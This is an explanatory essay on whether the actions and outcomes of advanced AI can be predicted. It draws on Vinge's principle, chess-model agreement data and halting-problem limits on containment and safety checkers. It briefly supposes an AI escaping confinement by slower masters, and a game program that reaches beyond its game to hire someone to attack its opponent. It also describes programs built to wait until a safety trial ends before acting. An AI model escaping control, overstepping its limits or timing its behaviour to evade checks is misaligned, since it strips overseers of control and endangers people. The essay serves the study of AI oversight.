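# Predicting the actions and the outcomes of advanced AI: what is possible in principle

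## What does it mean to predict an agent smarter than yourself?

Predicting an advanced AI system means saying in advance what a system better than the predictor at its task will do, or what will result from its actions. Since the first electronic computers, writers on computing have argued about whether anyone can do this. The answer matters to people who build or regulate AI systems, because they must decide whether to switch a system on before they can watch it run. In the standard example, a club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster opponent's next ten moves but knows with near certainty that the grandmaster will win. How far this pattern extends from chess to AI systems operating in the world is disputed.

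The *forecaster* is the person or system that makes the prediction, and the *agent* is whatever the prediction is about. An *action* is a single choice by the agent, such as a chess move or a command to a computer. An *outcome* is the state of the world that a series of actions leads to. A *goal* is the set of outcomes that an agent's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances.

### Four things to predict

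Predicting an agent smarter than yourself could mean predicting at least four things: its next action, the whole sequence of its actions, its goal, or the outcome. We can't say whether anyone can predict such an agent until we specify which of these we mean.

An example in *The intentional stance*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, shows how different these can be. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and an onlooker hears her side of the call. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The onlooker predicts that a car will soon pull up.

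The outcome, a car at the house within the hour with two people and a bottle inside, is fairly safe to predict. The goal didn't have to be inferred, because Mrs Gardner repeated it aloud. The caller's next action is hard to predict, since it could be putting on a coat, finishing an email or going to find the boss. Predicting the whole sequence, including every lane change and the choice of bottle, is practically impossible because errors compound. A forecaster who predicts each action correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets forty in a row right about 1.5% of the time. The outcome is still predictable because a driver who finds a road closed takes another one.

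Outcomes can also be harder to predict than actions. At a ticket barrier, any stranger can predict that the person in front will tap their card and walk through, without knowing where that person is going. When a chess player in check has only one legal reply, the next move is predictable, but the result of the game may still be uncertain. The interesting problem is to work out when outcomes are easier to predict and when actions are.

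Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for prediction. The first is to establish what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. Its most ambitious form is Laplace's impractical scheme for predicting the entire universe. The second is to rely on how the thing is designed, as people do when they predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The third is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals. Mrs Gardner's onlooker used this third strategy and predicted the car's arrival without any physics.

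Dennett concedes that reasoning from an agent's beliefs and goals yields a definite decision in many cases but not all. His rule is to credit the agent with the relevant truths that its experience has put within its reach, but a forecaster also can't credit a smarter agent with truths the forecaster doesn't know. If the agent has noticed an option that the forecaster has missed, the forecaster will predict the wrong action but may still predict the right outcome.

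More detailed forecasts are also harder to get right. "A car within the hour" is much easier to forecast than "a car at 6:42 with a bottle of Chianti in it". Dennett remarks that when astrological predictions come true, it is either by luck or because they are so vague that almost any event would have fitted them. Forecasts about AI can be just as vague ("it will have profound effects"). An outcome therefore needs a stated level of detail, and a forecast of it deserves credit only if it could have been wrong.

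### Calibrated and still useless

Forecasts about capable agents mostly have to be probabilities, and the basic test of a set of probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is *calibrated* when the probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still tell us little. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum for writing on reasoning and AI, illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an onlooker gives each a 5% probability. Deep Blue will play exactly one of them, so one in twenty of the onlooker's 5% predictions will come true. The onlooker is perfectly calibrated and needed to know only the rules of chess. The forecast is worthless as a guide to the game because it gives the same probability to a brilliant move and a blunder.

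So a good forecast has to be calibrated and also sharp, which means that it puts most of its probability on a few possibilities. Turing (1950) gives an example of a forecast that is informative without being exact. A digital computer could not predict exactly what answer a differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuous quantities, would give for the value of pi. But the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a questioner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The computer has the right distribution of answers, which is much more informative than 20% on each.

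Unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree. A forecaster facing a stronger agent can avoid false claims by spreading their probabilities more widely, and can know fairly exactly how ignorant they are. But checking calibration takes a long record of forecasts with known results, which exists for chess but not for the first AI system of a new kind.

### Chance, and the forecaster's own limits

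A forecaster can be unsure because an event is random or because they have not worked out the answer. A small puzzle of Turing's involves both kinds of uncertainty. The puzzle is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One way is to count upwards from 51, and another is to try numbers at random. If a machine tries them at random, using a physical source of randomness, no amount of thought will help a forecaster guess which number it will try first. But a successful search can only end at 81, because no other number in the range fits (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 squared is 81). A forecaster who has not done the arithmetic is unsure about that as well, but can work it out in a few minutes with a pencil.

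Philosophers call a reasoner *logically omniscient* if it knows every consequence of whatever it knows. Nobody is like this, but Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that once a fact is before the mind, all its consequences arrive with it. Machines surprised Turing himself largely because he had calculated too little or too hastily. For example, he would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had assumed it, and be surprised by the result.

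A second example of Turing's separates a forecaster's lack of information from a lack of computation. Turing had set up a small programme on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Such a programme need not involve chance. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs lacks the code, but once given it would only need to run it, which a second computer could do in two seconds. The same machine is unpredictable to one forecaster and easily predictable to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a machine is unpredictable without specifying who is forecasting, what information they have and how much time they have.

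When the agent is smarter than the forecaster, much of the uncertainty comes from the forecaster's limited understanding rather than from randomness in the agent. A grandmaster's move surprises the club player because the grandmaster has seen further, even if nothing about the choice was random. Real systems can combine both sources of uncertainty. Turing thought it probably wise to build a random element into a learning machine, because random search is often a good way to find solutions.

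### Smarter at what?

"Smarter" here means better at reaching goals in a stated domain, so an agent can be smarter than you in one domain and not in another. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Learning machines of the same period played chess at a fair amateur level. The checkers programs were smarter than their programmers only at checkers, and even there they were clumsy in the endgame because they kept applying a strategy suited to a crowded board.

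A domain also has to allow one player to be smarter than another. Tic-tac-toe has a complete theory, as Wiener notes, and nobody outplays an adult who has learned it.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, preferred to say that machines can surpass people at tasks by being faster and more precise, without surpassing their intelligence. Under the definition used here, such a machine still counts as smarter in the domain if its speed is what lets it reach the goal. But speed and quality of thought may affect prediction differently. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would produce a single human insight.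 If he is right, a forecaster with enough time could retrace the reasoning of a mind that is merely faster, but extra time might not help at all with a mind that is different in kind.

### From Lovelace to the "opaque wall"

The fear that machines would do things their makers could not foresee began as an argument against people who denied that this was possible. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Lovelace also pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, so long as somebody knew the series of operations, so the claim was not that the operator would know the answers in advance.

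Turing took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." A machine can surprise someone without originating anything, so the reply settles little about originality. It matters more for prediction, because it shows that a person can write a machine's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. Turing expected the gap between writing the rules and knowing their consequences to widen with machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, yet still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

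Ten years later Wiener attacked the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, pointing to programs that learn. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move with fixed numerical weights, for pieces gained, mobility and so on, and plays the move with the highest score. Its human opponent soon gets to know its rigid "chess personality". A learning program stops from time to time, reviews its past games, and resets the weights to the values that would have corresponded best to winning. Tricks that used to beat it may then fail. Wiener admired generals and admirals who won by knowing their opponents' limitations, as Napoleon knew the rigidity of the Austrian commander Wurmser, and a learning program removes the limitations that made it easy to predict.

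Later writers often credit Wiener with the warning about "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", which is the line printed under his article's title. Wiener's own text is more careful. He allows that people may be able to understand any machine they make sooner or later, but warns that this understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is no longer any use. His claim is about limits of time and doesn't imply that the machine is unknowable.

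Vinge met this problem while writing fiction. The story "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, March 1966; listed in Vinge (1993), *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*) called for a sequel about the first human with technologically enhanced intelligence, but Vinge never wrote it. In a passage that LessWrong reproduces, Vinge recalls once trying something similar and getting a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character a bigger vocabulary, but has to think of a brilliant plan before writing it down.

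Vinge (1993) applied this difficulty to the course of history. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and said that people would then have to discard their old models. He wrote that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had been the first to encounter the problem, as "an opaque wall across the future".

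### Two positions

Two positions came out of this history, and they are easy to confuse, partly because both have Vinge's name attached.

The *event-horizon position* is that no one can predict anything useful about the world after superhuman intelligence exists. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, gave it that label in a survey of three schools of thought about the singularity, and separated a modest core claim from a strong one. The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that one must be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable". LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* gives the supporting argument that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be a superintelligence, and no human is one. It adds that this does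 not exclude all predictions. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a version of the argument as a formal proof, but restricts the result to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions and grants that statistical forecasts can beat guessing.

The rival view accepts *Vinge's principle*, which holds that one cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than oneself in a domain will do there. *Vingean uncertainty* is the further claim that as the agent gets more capable, the forecaster becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of their result. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its exact chess moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did, but they knew that it would steer towards winning positions.

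Vinge seems to have believed less strongly in an event horizon than the label suggests. In the 1993 paper, Vinge still offers "best guesses" about the world after the singularity and makes a forecast of the kind that the strong claim rules out. Arguing against proposals to confine a superhuman machine, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out. Vinge predicts the escape without predicting how it would happen.

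Different kinds of evidence bear on the two positions. The event-horizon position is that no sharp forecast about a superhuman agent will hold up, so a single one that does counts against it, and "the chess computer will beat you" is already one. Its defenders have a serious answer, which is that chess is a closed game with known rules and a known goal, whereas the world is open and its rules and goals are less clear. Vingean uncertainty is harder to defend because it includes a claim to knowledge. The forecaster needs to know the agent's goal, and the agent needs enough of a *competence margin*, meaning that it is better at reaching its goal than the task or its opponents require. Even then, the forecaster can be confident only about the part of the outcome that the goal concerns. Someone who knows that Deep Blue plays to win cannot infer from this how long the game will last or which pieces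 will be left on the board.

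## Does greater intelligence make an agent's actions unpredictable?

A forecaster can't predict every move of a stronger player, unaided and at the player's own speed, because doing so would make the forecaster just as strong. Measurements from chess partly contradict the much broader conclusion people often draw from this, that smarter agents are harder to predict in general.

### The imitation argument

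The case for Vinge's principle, which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* (Arbital is a wiki about AI alignment) illustrates with Deep Blue, is an argument about copying. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- The forecaster can name the agent's move in any position that might come up, in time to use it.
- The forecaster is able to make the same moves.
- Whoever makes the same moves gets the same results.
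- The agent gets better results than the forecaster can.

A forecaster who could predict the agent's moves, make them and get the same results would be as good as the agent, which contradicts the last premise. At least one of the four premises must therefore be false. In chess, both players are allowed to make the same moves, the moves determine the result, and past games show who is stronger. So the false premise must be that the forecaster can predict the agent's moves.

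The words "any position" matter because a fan can memorise every move of a famous game without getting better at chess, since the next opponent will play different moves.

Outside board games, the other premises often fail. Someone who could predict a billionaire's every purchase wouldn't gain the money to make it, and someone who knew where a surgeon would cut next wouldn't gain the skill to do it. The same action can also have different results for different agents, as when a threat that works for a large army fails for a small one. The argument therefore applies only to the part of an agent's advantage that comes from choosing better actions. When the advantage lies in money, access or dexterity, a weaker forecaster might be able to predict the agent completely. For example, an AI system that holds the passwords to a company's servers can do things that an outsider can't, even if the outsider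 foresees every one of them.

Yampolskiy's 2019 proof extends the argument from chess to every domain. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof refutes the claim that a person can predict all of the decisions, but it doesn't show that the person would get many of them wrong. Its conclusion would hold even if a forecaster missed only one decision in a thousand. Yampolskiy's concession about statistical forecasts allows for this, and the proof sets no numerical limit on how accurate such forecasts can be.

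He suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observation shifts the forecaster's beliefs, a quantity known as Bayesian surprise. He also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. This rule goes well beyond the proof and, unlike the proof, could turn out to be wrong when tested against data.

### More time, a copy, or a second look

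According to Arbital, the designer of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment under the page that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its whole computation on paper.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't contradict the imitation argument. It shows that "better than the forecaster" has to mean better with the same time and tools. If a program takes a billion steps to choose a move, a person who does one step per second needs about 32 years to work out that move. Given 32 years per move, that person could also play as well as the program.

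A forecaster with a second computer can avoid the delay by running a copy of the agent and reading off the answer, as would have been possible with Turing's small programme on the Manchester machine. Whether running a program is sometimes the only way to learn what it will do is a question that arises for unintelligent programs too. But a copy gives exact predictions only if the agent contains no randomness. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey asks whether DeepMind's Go program would have made its most famous move again from the same position with the same training. The program samples possible continuations at random while choosing a move, so a copy might have chosen a different one. Randomness also limits predictions of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that learns by playing against itself. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to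 predict Leela's choices and noted that a perfect score was impossible, partly because its self-play involves chance and partly because some positions have several best moves.

The imitation argument also concerns only what the forecaster knows before the move. A club player who would never have found a grandmaster's sacrifice can often see why it works after it is played, because following a line of play is easier than finding it.

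Greater intelligence often makes an agent's actions unpredictable, but not always. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent wins by means that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Its example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the physics that explains why it works. This claim doesn't follow from the agent being a better player, because it also assumes that the agent knows relevant facts that the forecaster doesn't.

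Go may have reached a mild version of this. Even top professionals do not understand all of the moves that Go programs make, according to extracts from a 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article that the forum user towforce posted on TalkChess. One professional describes learning from the programs as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Unlike the owner of the sketch, these players can at least see that the moves win.

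### Being right 60% of the time

Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of correctly predicting each of a stronger player's moves, independently of the others. The 60% is illustrative, though real chess models come close to it. In a game of 40 moves, the forecaster will be right about 24 times. The chance of being right all 40 times is 0.6^40, or about 1.3 in a billion. To have an even chance of predicting every move, the forecaster would have to be right 98.3% of the time.

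That is the chance if the forecaster sees the board before each guess. To predict the whole game in advance, the forecaster must also predict the opponent's 40 moves. If each of those guesses is also 60% likely to be right, the chance falls to about 2 in a billion billion.

Real moves aren't independent, and this changes the figure a lot. If 80% of moves were predictable in half of all games and 40% in the other half, the average would still be 60%. But the chance of predicting every move in a randomly chosen game would be about 7 in 100,000, roughly fifty thousand times higher than if moves were independent. That is still very unlikely, so Vinge's principle can be true of a player whose next move is usually predictable.

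Some evidence supports a partial version of the imitation argument, in which a forecaster who is right most of the time must play fairly well. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) cites a neural network by Ruoss and colleagues that picked the first choice of Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess program, 63.5% of the time. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating playing against people online.

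Agreement is only loosely linked to strength, though, because replacing one good move with another does no harm, while a single blunder can lose the game. The main principle of Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* is that matching a computer's choice means much less when one move clearly stands out than when many are nearly equal. A weak player can score well by naming every obvious recapture and still be unable to predict what the stronger player will do at the moments that decide the game.

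Chess programs provide a direct test of how well weaker players predict stronger ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, gave many programs the same positions from human games and counted how often each pair chose the same move. They used versions of Leela from different stages of its training, whose internal ratings can't be compared with human ratings. They also weakened Stockfish by limiting its depth, or how many turns ahead it could search.

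| Weaker version | Stronger version | Same move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | Leela 3200 | 28% |
| Leela 1600 | Leela 3200 | 36% |
| Leela 2200 | Leela 3200 | 48% |
| Leela 2700 | Leela 3200 | 62% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 45% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 63% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 69% |

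Every weaker version predicts a good part of what the strongest version does, and versions closer to it in strength predict more. This is what we would expect from Yampolskiy's rule of thumb. But the rows compare each program only with stronger versions of itself.

### Are stronger players harder to predict?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mainly wanted to predict people. They built Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million games between people in one narrow rating band on the chess site Lichess. The average rating there is about 1,525, and a tenth of players are above 2,000. A Maia network picks the move that a person at its level is likely to make, even if it is a bad one. In their tests, they left out the opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

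At their best, the networks predicted the human move from 50.8% of the time, for the one trained on games by players rated around 1,100, to 52.9%, for the one trained on games by players rated around 1,900. Later models are more accurate. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves on a set of 884,049 positions from fast games, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia.

Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, tested another network on 100,000 positions from each of eleven rating bands. It predicted the human move 49.5% of the time for players below 1,100, 55.4% for those in the 1,500s, 57.4% for those in the 1,900s and 56.8% for those at 2,000 or above. The human move was among its top five guesses about 91% of the time. An earlier model, *Maia-2* (2024), shows much the same pattern. Kumar S gives its accuracy as 51.7% for "Skilled" players (up to 1,600), 54.2% for "Advanced" players (1,600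 to 2,000) and 53.9% for "Master" players (above 2,000).

Over most of this range, better players are slightly easier to predict, probably in large part because they make fewer mistakes. A position offers many bad moves and usually only a few good ones, so a player who makes fewer mistakes has fewer likely moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that good moves were easier to predict than bad ones, and that every model did better in positions where the best move was far ahead of the second best. Kumar S reports that Otter regularly underpredicts blunders because it gives more weight to the sensible moves that most people make.

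This doesn't show that a weak player can predict a strong one. The forecaster was a network trained on billions of positions, and a player rated 2,000 is far below the best humans, who reach about 3,000. But we can use the 2020 agreement figures to see how well one forecaster predicts an agent as it gets much stronger. The Maia network for 1,900-rated players chose the same move as Leela 1000 in 28% of positions, Leela 1600 in 36%, Leela 2200 in 45% and Leela 3200 in 63%. The strongest version was the easiest to predict, even easier than the people whose games Maia was trained on.

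This result warrants caution because the weakest Leela plays close to randomly, Maia borrows its architecture from Leela, and one program is more consistent than a crowd of people. Still, Yampolskiy's rule of thumb implies that Maia's predictions should have become less accurate as Leela grew stronger relative to it, and they became more accurate. The rule fits when the forecaster is a weaker version of the agent but fails here, so it can't be a general law.

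We can also measure how often people play an engine's first choice. In the 2020 study, depth-limited versions of Stockfish matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela matched them 46% of the time. Better players matched Stockfish more often. At depth 15, its match rate was about five percentage points higher with players rated 1,900 than with those rated 1,100. In Go, where professionals now train with programs every day, the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. The games are too different to compare the percentages directly. Shin is also trying to win, not to guess what a program would do, so his 37% may understate how well he could predict one.

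A forecaster can also predict how many of a player's moves will match a computer's without predicting which ones. Regan's model, as *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* describes it, uses a player's rating to give every legal move a probability. From these probabilities it projects how often the player should agree with the computer, with a margin of error. By the imitation argument, a weaker player can't keep finding an engine's moves unaided, so one who agrees with the computer far more often than projected may be getting computer help.

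### Surprise without superior intelligence

An agent can be unpredictable without being intelligent. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy. A chess player who picks legal moves at random is harder to predict than Deep Blue, but much less likely to win.

Private information has a similar effect. Even a poor poker player is hard to read when nobody else can see their cards. Kumar S measured how much a forecaster gains from knowing more. A version of Otter given only the board and the players' ratings was right 47.6% of the time. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the time control and clock raised it to 55.2%. The players' skill was the same in each test, and only the forecaster's information changed.

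An agent can also surprise people by searching in an unfamiliar way. Arbital notes that a program less capable than a person might still search parts of a problem that people have difficulty searching, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior fit this description. Being a better player may not help a forecaster much if it works differently from the agent. In the 2020 study, Stockfish at depth 15, the strongest engine tested, agreed with Leela 3200 on 47% of moves, the same share as Stockfish at depth 1. Maia, which shares Leela's design, agreed on 63%.

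The best-known surprising move by a machine is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. That figure is an estimate of what a human would do, although people often cite it as a measure of how unpredictable AlphaGo was. Someone who expected AlphaGo to play like a person would have been badly wrong, but a forecaster who understood how it evaluated positions might have given the move a much higher probability. As Bailey observes, the program must have assigned the move a very high value to outweigh the low probability that a human would play it.

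Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 probability for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Lee lost the match, but by this measure his move was as improbable as AlphaGo's most famous one. Such moves are also less rare than they sound. If 300 of the moves available on a 361-point Go board each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human would play one of them about 3% of the time.

### Superior intelligence without surprise

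Greater intelligence alone doesn't make an agent unpredictable either. Arbital limits Vinge's principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where a practised adult already plays perfectly and a superintelligence can't find better moves. The adult may not know which of several equally good moves the superintelligence will choose, but none of them will make the adult lose.

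Arbital adds that this exception holds only if the tic-tac-toe program has no way to act outside the game. If the program could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would no longer be acting in a solved domain. Many real tasks raise the same difficulty, because a forecaster may know the best way to do the task as its designers understood it, while the agent has options that nobody thought to include.

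Even in a complicated domain, some decisions are simple without being forced. A chess player who can recapture a queen for free will nearly always do so, and a skilled player is more likely to do it than a beginner, who might not notice the chance. Greater capability makes an agent more predictable when the forecaster knows the single best action, because the agent is more likely to find it. Capability doesn't help in this way when the forecaster doesn't know the best action or when there are several.

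### Intelligence is not one quantity

The chess results compare players at a single game, but Yampolskiy's proof covers every domain, so it needs a single scale on which a person either is or isn't as smart as a superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no single formula for weighting them is best. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about as plausible will give it a very different score.

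They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

If they are right, the proof shows less than it seems to. Someone who could predict all of a system's chess decisions would be as good as the system at chess, but not necessarily at law or cooking. The proof would then amount to a separate argument for each task, rather than one theorem about superintelligence. Each argument would apply only where the system is better than the forecaster, and would have the exceptions for simple decisions, extra time and copies of the system.

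Strangeness also makes a system hard to predict on tasks it does worse than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel an image, such as calling a strawberry a toy poodle, by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Nobody would predict this error by asking what a sensible viewer would say.

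But the errors aren't random. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. A forecaster who measured those features could predict many of the mistakes without being better than the classifier at anything. Studying a system can remove this sort of unpredictability, but the sort that the imitation argument describes remains unless the forecaster becomes as capable as the agent or gets a machine to help.

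A defender of Yampolskiy's proof could fairly reply that the proof doesn't need a single scale if the superintelligence is better at everything. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of a decathlon wins however the judges weight the events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, comes close to this condition because it requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

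Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an uneven system is much more likely, because AI systems and people are built so differently that people will probably keep some advantages. This is a prediction about future technology, so arguments about the meaning of "intelligence" can't settle it. With an uneven system, a forecaster has to ask, for each task, whether the system does it better than the forecaster or only differently.

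## Do theorems about computation rule out predicting an advanced AI?

Theorems about computation rule out a single method that correctly predicts every program, but they don't rule out predicting a particular AI system. They apply to simple programs as much as to clever ones, whereas the imitation argument applies only when the agent is better than the forecaster.

Some writers on AI draw stronger conclusions. Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility among the results strongly related to the unpredictability of AI. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove mathematically that misalignment, meaning AI behaviour at odds with human values, is inevitable. How well the theorems support such claims depends on what the theorems assume.

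### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to work out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. No program can solve it for every case, and Turing proved an equivalent result in 1936.

The proof starts by assuming that someone has a checker that always gives the right answer. We can use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". When Contrary receives its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker answers, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

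This proof applies only to a checker that always answers, is always right and accepts every program, with no limit on how long programs run or how much memory they use. It doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "I don't know". Nor does it show that any ordinary program is unpredictable. Anyone can see, for example, that a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never stop. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe the finished run as a witness that anyone can check, and point out that a program that runs forever has no similar witness.

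Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. It concerns *semantic* properties, which depend on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. A checker can easily settle some questions about the code itself, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states (*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, 2026).

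### A program that defeats every harm-checker

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to AI. It assumes a best case, in which people have written a perfect set of control strategies in a precise programming language. It then asks whether a checker could decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans.

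The proof that no checker can always determine whether a program is harmful uses a program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm takes any program and input, runs that program in isolation, and then performs a harmful operation. The isolated run can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm only if that run ends. A checker that could always determine whether HaltHarm was harmful could therefore determine whether the program inside it stops, which no checker can do for every program and input.

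To extend this result to superintelligent machines, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that such a machine can run any program a computer can run, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. The paper concludes that no program can solve the containment problem.

Under the paper's definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act when there isn't. A strategy that blocks everything would meet the first requirement, and so would one that blocks every program it can't verify is harmless. The theorem shows only that any strategy that never lets a harmful program through will also stop some harmless ones.

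The proof barely relies on intelligence either. HaltHarm is a few lines long and does no planning, and an ordinary laptop can also run arbitrary programs. If the theorem made superintelligence unpredictable in some practical sense, it would make a phone unpredictable in the same sense. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety.

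### What a record of good behaviour can prove

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out more exactly which forecasts the halting problem prevents. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper is given the rules and unlimited time, but must support each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finitely many steps. He considers three rules separately.

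| Rule | Can evidence expose every program that breaks it? | Can evidence clear every program that keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program performs a forbidden operation, the record shows it at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A record without one doesn't prove that the program will never perform one, because it could do so at the next step. A leak of secret information can be impossible to confirm even after it happens. If one of the two reports has an extra line, the program may have leaked the secret, or the same line may just appear later in the other report. A customer who has waited a year for an answer also can't conclude that none will come, because it might come tomorrow.

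One of his examples is an ordinary-looking program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians haven't been able to prove or refute the conjecture. So nobody can say for certain what the program will eventually do, even though each line is easy to understand. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so a test would have to run for an extremely long time to catch the program even if it is unsafe.

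Pérez-Acle also measured how often this problem arises in programs not designed to cause it. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, watching 32 steps missed 0.2%, and watching 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

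Random strings of instructions aren't much like AI systems, and he warns that a different mix of programs would give different rates. Still, the result shows that a short trial may reveal a lot about a program's later behaviour, provided nobody wrote the program to defeat the test. No fixed trial length works against a program written to do that, because it can wait until the trial is over.

Checkers also fail to certify some safe programs, and those programs needn't be much longer than the checker. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it can't certify. The program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the checker would certify an unsafe program, so none can exist. The search therefore never succeeds and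 the program is safe, but the checker can never certify it. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a related result, that any fixed checker of this kind fails to certify compliant systems once their complexity passes some threshold.

### One program at a time

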